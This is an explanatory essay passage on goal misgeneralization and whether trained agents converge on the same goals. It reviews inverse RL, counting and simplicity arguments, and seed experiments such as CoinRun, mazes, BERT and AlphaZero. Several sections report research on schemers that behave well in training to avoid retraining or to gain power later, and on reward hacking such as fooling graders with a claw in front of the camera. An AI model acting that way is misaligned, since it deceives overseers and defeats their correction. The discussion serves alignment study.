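A wrong assumption about how an agent makes choices can also lead to wrong conclusions about its goals. Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no simple model of human choice is fully accurate. They cite experiments in which a mistaken model caused large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the model improved. The problem is less severe for an agent that has shown great skill at many different tasks, because bad planning is then a poor explanation of its behaviour.

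### Goals and habits

The agent in the corridor may have no goal and may have learned only to run right. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training produces a goal, which they describe as a set of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes. They would like future work to examine how often this assumption holds.

Finding a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour is no evidence that the agent has a goal. The second of Armstrong and Mindermann's unhelpful pairs fits any behaviour, including that of a robot that turns left on Tuesdays and right on other days. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a stricter standard. His *intentional stance* treats a system as having beliefs and desires because doing so helps to predict it. By this standard, attributing a goal to an agent is justified only if it predicts what the agent does in new situations better than a list of habits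 would. Armstrong's essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts Dennett's stance with one taken to satisfy a person's preferences.

Two tests distinguish the possibilities in the corridor. In the second, a wall blocks the direct way, and the only route to the right-hand end starts with a step to the left.

| Agent | Coin at the left end, no wall | Coin at the right end, wall |
|---|---|---|
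| wants the coin | left | left |
| wants the right-hand end | right | left |
| runs right from habit | right | right, into the wall |

An agent that seems to have the goal of reaching a coin could instead have a set of habits, such as one of stepping left at walls and another for pits. But each new kind of obstacle needs another habit, while the goal of reaching the coin covers them all. If an agent gets round many kinds of obstacle it has never met before, its behaviour is therefore hard to explain without a goal, although no finite number of tests can rule out a long enough list of habits.

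When many goals fit an agent's behaviour, the agent may still have one definite goal. In that case *w* has a true value that the observer doesn't yet know, and moving the coin or looking inside the network might reveal it. If the agent is a collection of habits, *w* may have no true value, and the goals that fit its training behaviour are then just different descriptions of what it did.

Such a network will still do something definite when the coin moves, depending on how its habits extend to a scene that was not in its training. Two networks with identical training records may extend their habits differently. A network could also fall in between, chasing the coin flexibly in levels that look familiar and running right in strange ones. Neither of two such networks has a single goal that could match the other's, so an observer would have to compare their behaviour across many new situations.

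## Whether task breadth, model size and simplicity narrow the choice of goals

Many goals can fit the same behaviour in training, but training might still favour one of them. Task breadth, model capacity and simplicity bias are thought to lead separate networks to the same representation of the world. If they had the same effect on goals, two competent robots would have the same goals, even though this isn't logically necessary.

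### More tasks or different tasks

Huh and colleagues argue that every new task rules out the representations that don't work for it. But a new task rules out a goal only if a robot with that goal would lose reward on that task.

Suppose that in training, every door where a robot earns a reward has the same ten properties, which no other door has. It has the address on the parcel's label, it is blue, its number is lit, a customer is waiting behind it, and so on. The designers care only about the address, but the robot could come to want doors with any one of these properties, or with several at once. That makes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible goals, all of which lead the robot to the same doors in training.

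Then one customer paints her door red, and the robot earns its usual reward for delivering there. A robot whose goal required a blue door would have driven past. Blue is part of 512 of the combinations, so this episode rules out those goals and leaves 511. Each row of the table starts again from the original 1,023.

| Rewarded deliveries added to training | Goals left |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to doors with all ten properties | 1,023 |
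| 1 to a door that isn't blue | 511 |
| 9, each to a door without a different irrelevant property | 1 |
| 1 to a door with the right address and none of the other properties | 1 |

If each irrelevant property were present at random half the time, ten deliveries would have a 99% chance of leaving only the address.

The thousand ordinary deliveries would still improve the robot's world model, because they contain new traffic, staircases and dogs, and a robot that predicts these badly delivers fewer parcels. So the same data can keep correcting a robot's world model long after it has stopped narrowing down the robot's goal.

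Designers can look for episodes in which wrong goals lose reward, such as CoinRun levels where the coin has moved. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, assumes that they eventually include enough of these episodes in training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, doubts that designers can think of every property that happens to go along with reward. For example, they can only vary the door's colour if it occurs to them that colour might matter.

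### When the goal arrives as an instruction

Training a robot on many different instructions rules out many fixed goals. A robot whose goal was always to reach the harbour, for example, would lose reward whenever someone sent it elsewhere. At least three goals still fit this training: doing what was asked, pleasing the person who grades the work, and getting the reward.

Hubinger describes goals like these as *pointers*. A duckling hatches without a detailed idea of its mother and follows the first thing it sees, which is usually her. A network's goal might likewise be whatever a certain person says, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever the head of the company says. Even "the reward" could mean the result of a formula or the numbers stored in a particular computer.

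When these goals lead to different behaviour, training sometimes removes the intended one. Suppose a parcel is missing and the grader sees only a photograph of the doorstep. A robot that wants to please the grader leaves an empty box and gets a reward, while a robot that wants to do what was asked reports the loss and gets nothing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites a real case in which human graders rewarded a system for grasping a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to have grasped the ball. A wider range of tasks therefore narrows goals towards the intended one only if the rewards are correct.

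Suppose the designers discover the empty boxes and start to penalise them. A robot that wants the reward, and understands how people assign it, stops leaving empty boxes. This robot will try to do whatever the designers reward, so they can't remove its goal by correcting the rewards.

The same is true of a robot that, like Ben, obeys only so that it can reach the harbour later. Carlsmith calls a system a *schemer* if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. He gave a subjective probability of about 25% that a system trained with the usual methods would be a schemer, if it were somewhat better than humans, pursued goals coherently and understood its situation.

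Before a robot understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide its goal. If its goal is to reach the harbour, it drives there and loses reward. Carlsmith sees this period as a chance to remove bad goals early, but it may be short for a network that has already learned from text how engineers train networks.

### What a larger network adds

Small networks can end up with the same goal simply because they can't represent any other. If a network is so small that it can detect only a door's colour, its only possible goal from the list is to reach blue doors, so every training run that produces a goal produces that one. With two detectable properties there are three possible goals, and with ten there are 1,023.

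A larger network can learn to pursue the right address, which the small one could not, so it can earn rewards that the small one misses when door colours vary. But if the right address and the lit number always coincide in training, the extra size does not favour one goal over the other.

A larger network can also represent its own training. Ngo and colleagues expect capable systems to learn what behaviour their supervisors want and which algorithms people probably used to train them. In their test, a March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. A system can't aim to please graders without knowing that they exist, so this knowledge makes possible goals that a less capable network couldn't have.

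Ngo and colleagues also explain how a better world model can make a wrong goal more harmful. They describe an agent that plans with a learned model of what its actions lead to, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), and a learned model of how rewarding each situation is, p(rₜ | sₜ). If the reward model wrongly favours blue doors, improving the world model makes the agent better at finding them.

However, although a larger network can represent more wrong solutions, training won't necessarily pick one more often. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that wider networks usually do better than narrow ones on new data, and never worse if engineers adjust the training settings to the width. This evidence is about accuracy on new data, so it applies to goals only if training selects goals in a similar way.

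### Whether simplicity picks one goal

The ten-property example allowed only goals in which a set of properties must all hold, so it already assumed that training prefers simple goals. A robot's goal could in principle be any list of patterns, such as "blue and unlit, or red and lit with nobody at home". There are 1,024 patterns of ten properties and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ such lists. Half of these lists include the pattern in the training data, and each new kind of door only halves the number again. Without some bias towards simple goals, broad training would hardly narrow the choice.

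Such a bias can make separate training runs agree. Suppose designers train networks to sort shapes into two classes, one all blue and the other all red. The networks could sort equally well by colour or by shape. According to Hubinger, they always use colour. If robots acquired goals in this way, they would all have the same goal, even if their designers had intended a different one.

A bias towards simple goals can also fail to single out one goal. If the simplest goals are those that require the fewest properties, ten of the 1,023 goals are tied for simplest, and the address is only one of them. Which of the ten a system learns must then depend on something else, such as how easily a network detects each property.

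A learner that prefers simple world models usually predicts better, because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Carlsmith points out that this reason for preferring simplicity doesn't apply as readily to goals, because there are no "true goals" for a learner to get right unless some form of moral realism is true.

Simplicity might still matter because a simpler goal takes up less of the network. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the program needed to write down what the network computes, and that length depends on the programming language. Carlsmith mostly measures it by the number of weights the network needs.

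By Carlsmith's measure, the savings from a simpler goal look tiny. He estimates that a network with a trillion weights needs at most about a million to represent a concept such as honesty. But a capable network needs that concept in its world model whether or not honesty is its goal, so a simpler goal can save only on the extra weights that turn a concept into a goal. If the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), 50 bits are enough to give each one its own number. If each weight stores one bit, pointing to the intended concept takes at most about 50 more weights than pointing to the simplest one, or one twenty-billionth of the network. On these figures, representing honesty more efficiently could save far more weights than replacing it with a simpler goal.

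Carlsmith warns against relying on this picture of a numbered list of concepts. The picture also assumes that the network has a place for a goal that can hold any concept equally easily. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such a design, because the network would have to keep information and abilities that its current task never uses. If a robot's "goal" consists of hundreds of habits for finding doors and ringing bells, nobody could make it pursue photographs of boats by changing 50 weights. In that case, goals could differ greatly in how many weights would have to change to produce them, and the goals that required the fewest changes would be those that use the habits the robot already has.

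If almost any long-term goal can motivate good behaviour in training, a very strong preference for simplicity would give every system with such a goal the simplest one possible. Separate runs would then converge completely, on a goal that had nothing to do with their training. Carlsmith's example is a system that wants to maximise hydrogen, although its training was all about gold coins. He is sceptical of this prediction. Concepts that matter in training may be easier to turn into goals, but that would make the intended goal easier to learn too.

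### Counting goals

People have argued that training will probably produce an unintended goal because there are so many possible goals. Hubinger compares three kinds of network that behave equally well in training. The first has the same goals as its designers. The second has the goal of finding out what they want and doing it. The third has a different goal but does what they want during training. He borrows an analogy in which God is looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he fears hell.

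Hubinger compares three kinds of network that behave well in training. There is only one way to be a "Jesus", which has the intended goal itself, and there are a few ways to be a "Luther", which has a pointer to that goal. A "Pascal" can have any goal and plays along as a means to it. Hubinger argues that all three need much the same world model and planning ability, so they differ in complexity mainly in their goals. Pascals can have the simplest goals, but they are slower because they have to work out each time why they should play along. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of simpler goals.

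Carlsmith is also cautious about the counting itself. Almost every arrangement of car parts fails to make a working car, yet factories build cars. He imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ goals that lead to scheming for every goal that doesn't. If each step of training can halve the possibilities, 100 steps could overcome those odds, and he understands that a large training run may have more than a million steps. He prefers a "hazy" version of the argument, that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

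Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment they cite, a network trained on 992 additions of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 tables of answers agree with all 992 examples. Almost all of these tables are wrong on nearly all the other problems, but the network learned to solve additions it had never seen.

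Networks can represent bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to find such solutions. These networks got almost every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Networks trained in the ordinary way got 98.5% of new examples right, although many bad solutions lay close by.

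Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we know of no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In the ten-property example, the intended goal has a probability of 1 in 1,023 if all combinations of properties are equally likely. The probability is 1 in 100 if each number of required properties from one to ten is equally likely, and so is each combination of a given size. It is 1 in 10 if only single properties can be goals.

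*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same objection and recommends studying how training selects goals. In the comments below the post, its author adds that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has repeatedly produced legs.

Defenders of the counting argument reply that Belrose and Pope should count settings of the weights rather than tables of answers, because training selects among settings, and many settings can produce the same table. Suppose a program has 20 bits. If a rule takes up 5 of them, the other 15 can be anything, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs follow that rule, while only 4 programs follow a rule that takes up 18. By this count, simple rules are the most common, so one would expect networks to learn addition.

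Weighting goals by simplicity defends the counting argument against the example of arithmetic, but another commenter asked what counting then adds. Proponents still have to show that training favours unintended goals, and they can't do that by counting those goals.

The success of ordinary training also doesn't show whether a network is a schemer or wants to be helpful, because a schemer that knows arithmetic would answer new additions correctly too. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1%, about 250 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate. Their figure also rests on claims about how networks learn, for example that they tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape.

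Counting arguments are about whether training produces the *intended* goal. Whether two agents end up with the *same* goal is a separate matter. If training produces goal *g* with probability p(g), two independent runs end up with the same goal with probability

Σ p(g)².

If all 1,023 goals were equally likely, about one pair of robots in a thousand would share a goal. If training produced a desire for blue doors 95% of the time, at least 90% of pairs would share a goal, but hardly any robots would have the goal their designers intended.

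### Whether the path of training matters

Two training runs that start with different random weights could still produce models with the same goal, or small early differences could lead to models with different goals. Hubinger calls these possibilities low and high *path dependence*.

As evidence that the path matters, he cites copies of the language model BERT that sometimes generalised in completely different ways after further training on the same data. As evidence against this, he cites small networks that give seemingly random answers to arithmetic problems for a long time and then settle on an exact method. He also cites work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who compared ordinary training with drawing weights at random until some happened to fit the data. The two methods produced a given solution with similar probabilities, which suggests that the steps of training matter little.

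In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that the result of training depends little on the path it takes, while Carlsmith guesses that the path matters. The arithmetic networks are weak evidence about goals, because only an exact method gets every sum right, whereas a robot whose goal is the right address can earn exactly the same reward as one whose goal is lit numbers.

Suppose Ada learns early that blue doors bring rewards, while Ben learns that lit numbers do. Either rule works for nearly every delivery, so at first both robots gain more from learning about streets and traffic than from correcting their goals. By the time the exceptions matter, each has a detailed world model that includes what its designers want.

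Hubinger describes two ways training could then raise their rewards. It could replace "blue doors" with a pointer to what the designers want, and Ada and Ben might end up with the same goal. Or it could extend Ada's goal to reaching as many blue doors as possible forever, which would give her a reason to deliver to red doors for now so that nobody retrains her. Her reward would then no longer depend on which goal she has, so training would no longer tend to correct it. If the same happened to Ben, both robots would behave perfectly in training while keeping the different goals they picked up at the start.

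Carlsmith raises two doubts about this story. First, training changes the weights in small steps and usually keeps a change only if it raises the reward. It isn't clear that extending a goal partway into the future would raise the reward. Second, once the goal no longer affects the reward, it might drift, or training might simplify it. If the simplest goal were the same for both robots, Ada's and Ben's goals could still become the same.

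### When the same goal leads to the same policy

Two robots with the same goal and the same map can still act differently when several actions are tied for best. For a single robot in a fixed environment, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. If exactly one action has the highest Q in every state, perfect robots must have the same policy. For example, if the goal is to reach a customer as quickly as possible and the bridge is the fastest route, both robots will take it.

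This agreement can fail when several choices are equally good. In a city with a regular grid of streets, a robot that has to go three blocks east and three blocks north can choose among 20 equally short routes. If it has to go ten blocks in each direction, there are 184,756. Two perfect robots can take different routes every day and earn the same reward.

Some training methods settle ties. Engineers often add a penalty for moving away from the choices that the network made before this stage of training. Belrose and Pope note that such training works like updating a prior belief, with the reward as evidence. For a single choice, the best policy is then unique:

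π(a) ∝ π₀(a) e^{r(a)/β},

where π₀ is the earlier policy, r(a) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If two routes earn the same reward and the earlier policy took the first 80% of the time, the new one does too (ignoring other routes). Robots that start from the same network would share this preference, but robots that start from different networks might not.

When several agents interact, the best policy for each can depend on what the others do. Suppose two robots meet in a narrow street. They pass if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they block each other.

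| | Second keeps left | Second keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps left | both pass | both stuck |
| First keeps right | both stuck | both pass |

If every robot keeps left, none gains by changing sides alone, and the same is true if every robot keeps right, so each arrangement is an *equilibrium*. Robots that trained together in one city may learn to keep left, and those in another city to keep right. They all have the same goal, to get past each other, but a robot from the first city will get stuck in the second.

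Limited computation also makes robots with the same goal act differently. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders in which to deliver 20 parcels, and a robot that checked a billion of them every second would need 77 years. Better methods can handle 20 parcels, but with hundreds of parcels and uncertain traffic, a robot has to rely on shortcuts. One robot might always drive to the nearest remaining address, while another finishes one district before starting the next. If one order is clearly the best, faster computers would bring their routes closer together, but robots from different cities could still keep to different sides of the street.

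## Experiments in which equally trained agents pursue different things

Since 2022, researchers have trained agents in simple video games and then changed the games so that goals that had led to the same behaviour now led to different behaviour. In some experiments, every training run ended up with the same unintended goal. Goals failed to converge only in the others, where runs that were identical except for their random seed pursued different things.

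*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general terms that an agent with a correct world model can perform perfectly in training and later competently pursue the wrong objective, as the corridor with the coin illustrated. The proof does not show how often training produces such an agent.

### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. The agents trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. After the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles and reached the end of the level, so they had kept their skill. Their behaviour was consistent across several random seeds.

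The researchers then varied the share of training levels that had the coin in a random place. When 2% of levels did, agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further. Even agents that had never trained on such a level collected the coin slightly more often than they would have collected an invisible one, so they didn't ignore it entirely.

A similar maze experiment was less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. This made the corner an unreliable guide, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

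In a third game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents kept pursuing keys, going out of their way to collect ones they could never use.

Even within one agent, two parts can learn different goals. The CoinRun agents had an *actor*, which chose the actions, and a *critic*, which predicted future reward and helped to train the actor. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, an actor following the critic's values should have stopped beside it. The actor had instead learned to go right, and it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

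### Shields without monsters

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained agents in a grid where an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one each time a monster caught it. A shield earned no points, but it destroyed the next monster to touch the agent. The best strategy was to collect shields while monsters remained, and then to collect apples.

One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. It favoured shields less than an agent that always preferred them would have, so its behaviour lay between the intended goal and the most extreme unintended one. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

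The short episodes gave the agent evidence that apples were worth points and shields were not, since it had received rewards for eating apples and never for collecting shields. But preferring shields reduced its reward only slightly in those 25 steps, so training did little to correct the preference.

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could still achieve the intended goal in the new situation. Their provisional test is whether a little more training would get it to do so. This definition excludes agents that have stopped working, such as one that got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down.

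### A thousand agents and a yellow line

In Langosco and colleagues' second maze task, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it seemed to pursue colour more than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this result. The agent received a shrunken picture of the maze, in which the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze that kept both objects visible and trained over 1,000 agents, usually 100 in each setting. Agents in the same setting differed only in their seed, which determined the starting weights and the training levels.

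Most of the agents were very good at the task, typically reaching an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement. An agent heading for a line sometimes stepped on the other object by accident. This happened about 20% of the time when that object was invisible, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

Of the first 100 agents, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went for the line and others still went for the gem. The first test alone would have suggested that nearly all of them had learned the same goal.

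The explanation lies in how the agents receive colour. A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a network can find a yellow line using either grid. On a black background, a red line is invisible in the green grid and a green line is invisible in the red one. If agents rely on one grid and prefer lines to gems when they can detect both, they should choose as follows:

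| Choice | Agent relying on red | Agent relying on green |
|---|---|---|
| red line or yellow gem | red line | yellow gem |
| green line or yellow gem | yellow gem | green line |
| red line or green line | red line | green line |

In new runs with black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between the red and green lines, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the red line and the yellow gem, so the explanation covers much, but not all, of the pattern.

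That explanation can't account for one result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel of the image contains any information. They expected these agents to behave alike, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose each. The yellow line had the right shape and the red gem had the right colour, so perhaps some agents had learned more about shape and others more about colour. The researchers leave the question open.

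Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare behaviour among 512 agents trained to reach a white line. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Each preference was measured over 1,000 test levels, which is too many for luck to produce a strong one. A search through thousands of measurements will still find some oddities by chance, and they dismiss a different result for that reason. If one run in 500 behaves unusually, a developer who tests 100 runs has an 82% chance of missing it.

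### Different goals or different eyesight?

Suppose Ben drives past a red door where he should have delivered a parcel because his camera doesn't register red. His goal may still be the same as Ada's. Similarly, an agent that relies on the green grid and goes to the gem might be looking for a line but failing to detect the red one. In that case, the seeds changed how the agents detect their goal but not the goal itself.

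One could test this by giving an agent evidence of its mistake and watching whether it changes its behavior. This test wouldn't have worked on the maze agents, because touching either object ended the episode and their networks had no memory. The question may also have no right answer for these agents. In training, the line and the patch of green were always the same thing, and a network that handles only this task can do so without representing them separately.

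This also makes the seed study a poor example of agents that share a world model and differ in their goals. The agents were equally skilled, but if the explanation is right, some ignored information that others used. A broader range of tasks might have forced every agent to use all three grids. The experiment doesn't show whether their preferences would then have agreed.

Other experiments are harder to explain by poor detection. The monster agent could tell shields from apples, since it collected both. In another game tested by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though its observations included the penalties. Either its goal was to follow its partner, or it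 had never learned to use the penalties as information.

The key-collecting agents showed both kinds of error. They overvalued keys, even though they could distinguish them from chests. They also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys they were carrying.

Recent work tests whether such preferences are at least consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some of them with a second object as the goal in a later stage. They then offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair. If an agent's preferences are coherent, one score per object should be enough to predict its choices:

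P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(score of A − score of B)}).

An agent that scores a red cross at 2 and a blue ring at 1, for example, should choose the cross 73% of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. These predictions were right 89.7% of the time, although training had not required the agents to rank these objects.

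This counts against the idea that the agents had only unrelated habits. But it doesn't rule out a detection shortcut, because a detector that responds strongly to crosses and weakly to rings would also produce consistent scores.

Researchers can read a very simple policy more directly than a network with millions of weights. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents whose policies are decision trees, made up of explicit if–then rules. In a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner, the rules were enough to solve that layout, but they also showed that the agent hadn't learned the general task.

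### Classifiers and chess openings

Language classifiers provided some of the earliest evidence that the random seed matters. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training runs differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the examples. On ordinary test questions, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer to 93.1% of questions on average.

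The researchers then used sentences designed to defeat shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a classifier that only checks whether the words match will conclude that it does. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the models relying on shortcuts and the models that generalised better had weights in separate regions, with worse-performing weights in between. Further training in small steps might therefore not turn one kind into the other.

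D'Amour, Heller and colleagues also varied the seed in pretraining in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They pretrained a larger version of BERT five times, then trained each copy further in 20 separate runs. On a task about which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. Yet the correlation between how a model treated "he" and "she" for each occupation and the share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, so some of the difference came from pretraining.

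These results concern learned rules, since classifiers don't pursue goals. The 100 models scored almost equally well on familiar cases but generalized differently to unfamiliar ones. Equally skilled agents would also have to generalize differently to end up with different goals.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns chess by playing against itself, offers a clearer separation between policy and goal. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), by McGrath and colleagues, compares four runs with different seeds at a position in the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening. These are the probabilities that each network gave to Black's two main replies after a million training steps:

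| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two moves. All four runs were trained to win, and either reply serves that goal about equally well. The different openings therefore don't show that the runs were aiming for different positions, since a shared goal and a near-tie between the moves explain the difference just as well.

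### One wrong goal or several

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model may fail in new situations. Sometimes the training data favours the wrong rule, and two identically trained models should then have the same defect. In one case they cite, a program for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. At other times, several rules fit the data equally well, and identically trained models may fail differently.

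CoinRun doesn't fit neatly into either category. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end both earned full reward, so the data favoured neither goal, but the runs still converged on the wrong one, going right. When training allows more than one goal, the design of the network and the training method can lead every run to the same one. This differs from the convergence that Huh and colleagues propose for representations, because nothing about the world made "go right" the correct answer.

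The same group of models can agree on one test and disagree on another. McCoy and colleagues' 100 classifiers all gave the wrong answer to the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary questions (the answer key was probably wrong on some of these), but they differed widely on questions that swapped subjects and objects. The maze agents mostly agreed about the red line and disagreed about the green one. Agreement on one test is therefore weak evidence that two agents have the same goal.

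Training history can make even unintended preferences predictable. Brown and Young found that agents trained on one object and then another continued to value features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, changing their order could noticeably change what an agent preferred. They also built a model with 57 adjustable numbers that predicted the choices of 298 agents from their training alone. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still worked for agents with two.

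A model based on these agents' training history predicted their choices well, which it could not have done if the seed had determined most of their preferences. But Brown and Young trained only one agent per seed and object sequence, so they couldn't measure the seed's contribution directly. Their agents generalised more by shape than by colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues reported, so a pattern found in one set-up may not hold in another.

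Developers can manage a defect more easily when the agents share it, because tests on one agent show what the others will do. If the defect varies by seed, developers have to test the particular agent that people will use. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend treating such test results as facts about individual models, not about a design or a training method.

### Choosing the levels that matter

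Adding random coin positions worked in CoinRun because the researchers knew which goals they wanted to separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied a method that doesn't require this knowledge. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible score) is high, and the agent trains on those levels.

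Suppose cheese is worth 1 point and lies away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner scores nothing in those levels but loses only 0.01 points on average across all levels, so ordinary training may stop before correcting it. The adversary would pick only from those levels, where the mouse's regret is 1, so the mouse would have to learn to find the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy pursuing the wrong goal can be close to optimal by the usual standard, average reward, if the levels that separate that goal from the right one are rare enough. But they also prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible has an expected score within ε of the best for every mixture of the available levels.

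The adversary also responds to whichever goal an agent has picked up. If Ada went for blue doors and Ben for lit numbers, the adversary would send Ada to red doors and Ben to unlit numbers. The method could therefore help whether all runs share the same wrong goal or each run has a different one.

In three small grid games, ordinary training led to the wrong goal unless separating levels made up about 10% of all levels in two games and 1% in the third. (In CoinRun, 2% had been enough.) In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of the regret method succeeded with 1% separating levels. The strongest version succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But it used the exact best score for each level, which designers of realistic tasks rarely know.

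Without that information, the method has to estimate the best possible score from what agents have achieved so far. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom reached a high score by chance in the levels that mattered, so the adversary underestimated the regret in those levels and chose others. The most flexible version of the method then did worse than ordinary training.

The adversary must also be able to find or create levels that separate the goals, and the reward in those levels must be correct. If the simulator has no red doors, the method can't reveal that a robot wants blue ones. The guarantee covers only behaviour in the available levels, so an agent like Ben, who performs well now in order to reach the harbour later, could satisfy it without having the intended goal.

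## Knowing what humans value and acting on it

The agents in those games learned their goals from pixels and points, whereas a language model trains on an enormous amount of writing about what people want before it receives any reward for being helpful. Some researchers therefore hope post-training could attach a model's goal to a concept of human values it already has. This would work only if the concept is accurate and the model acts on it.

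### The friend and the trickster

Anything that predicts people well has to represent what they want. If a story describes a woman learning that her brother has sold their mother's ring, a language model will predict the rest badly unless it represents what the ring meant to her. Such a representation is an *evaluative concept*, and an agent can have one without being motivated by it.

Margaret, a widow, is lonely and misses having people ask for her advice. A friend and a confidence trickster both know this. If V(a) is how good an action *a* would be for Margaret by her own standards, the two men choose differently:

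friend: the *a* with the highest V(a)

trickster: the *a* with the highest P(Margaret pays | a) × the sum he asks for

V matters to the trickster too, because Margaret will pay only if she likes what she thinks she is getting, so he asks for her advice about an investment. Understanding her wishes more accurately would make the friend more helpful and the trickster richer, so testing how well each man understands her wouldn't show which of them to trust.

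A language model can play a saint or a villain on request. It needs a concept of goodness for both, since a convincing villain has to know how to seem good. The character it plays therefore depends on the prompt and on post-training rather than on its concepts.

### Natural abstractions

A model can predict people well without having a usable concept of what they value. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The simulation contains their values, since it predicts everything they do, but no part of it represents those values. Anyone who wanted to use them as a goal would first have to work out how the molecules encode them. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest would have no part that represents trees. Yet real networks trained only to predict often have a single unit, or a simple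 direction in their activity, that responds to trees.

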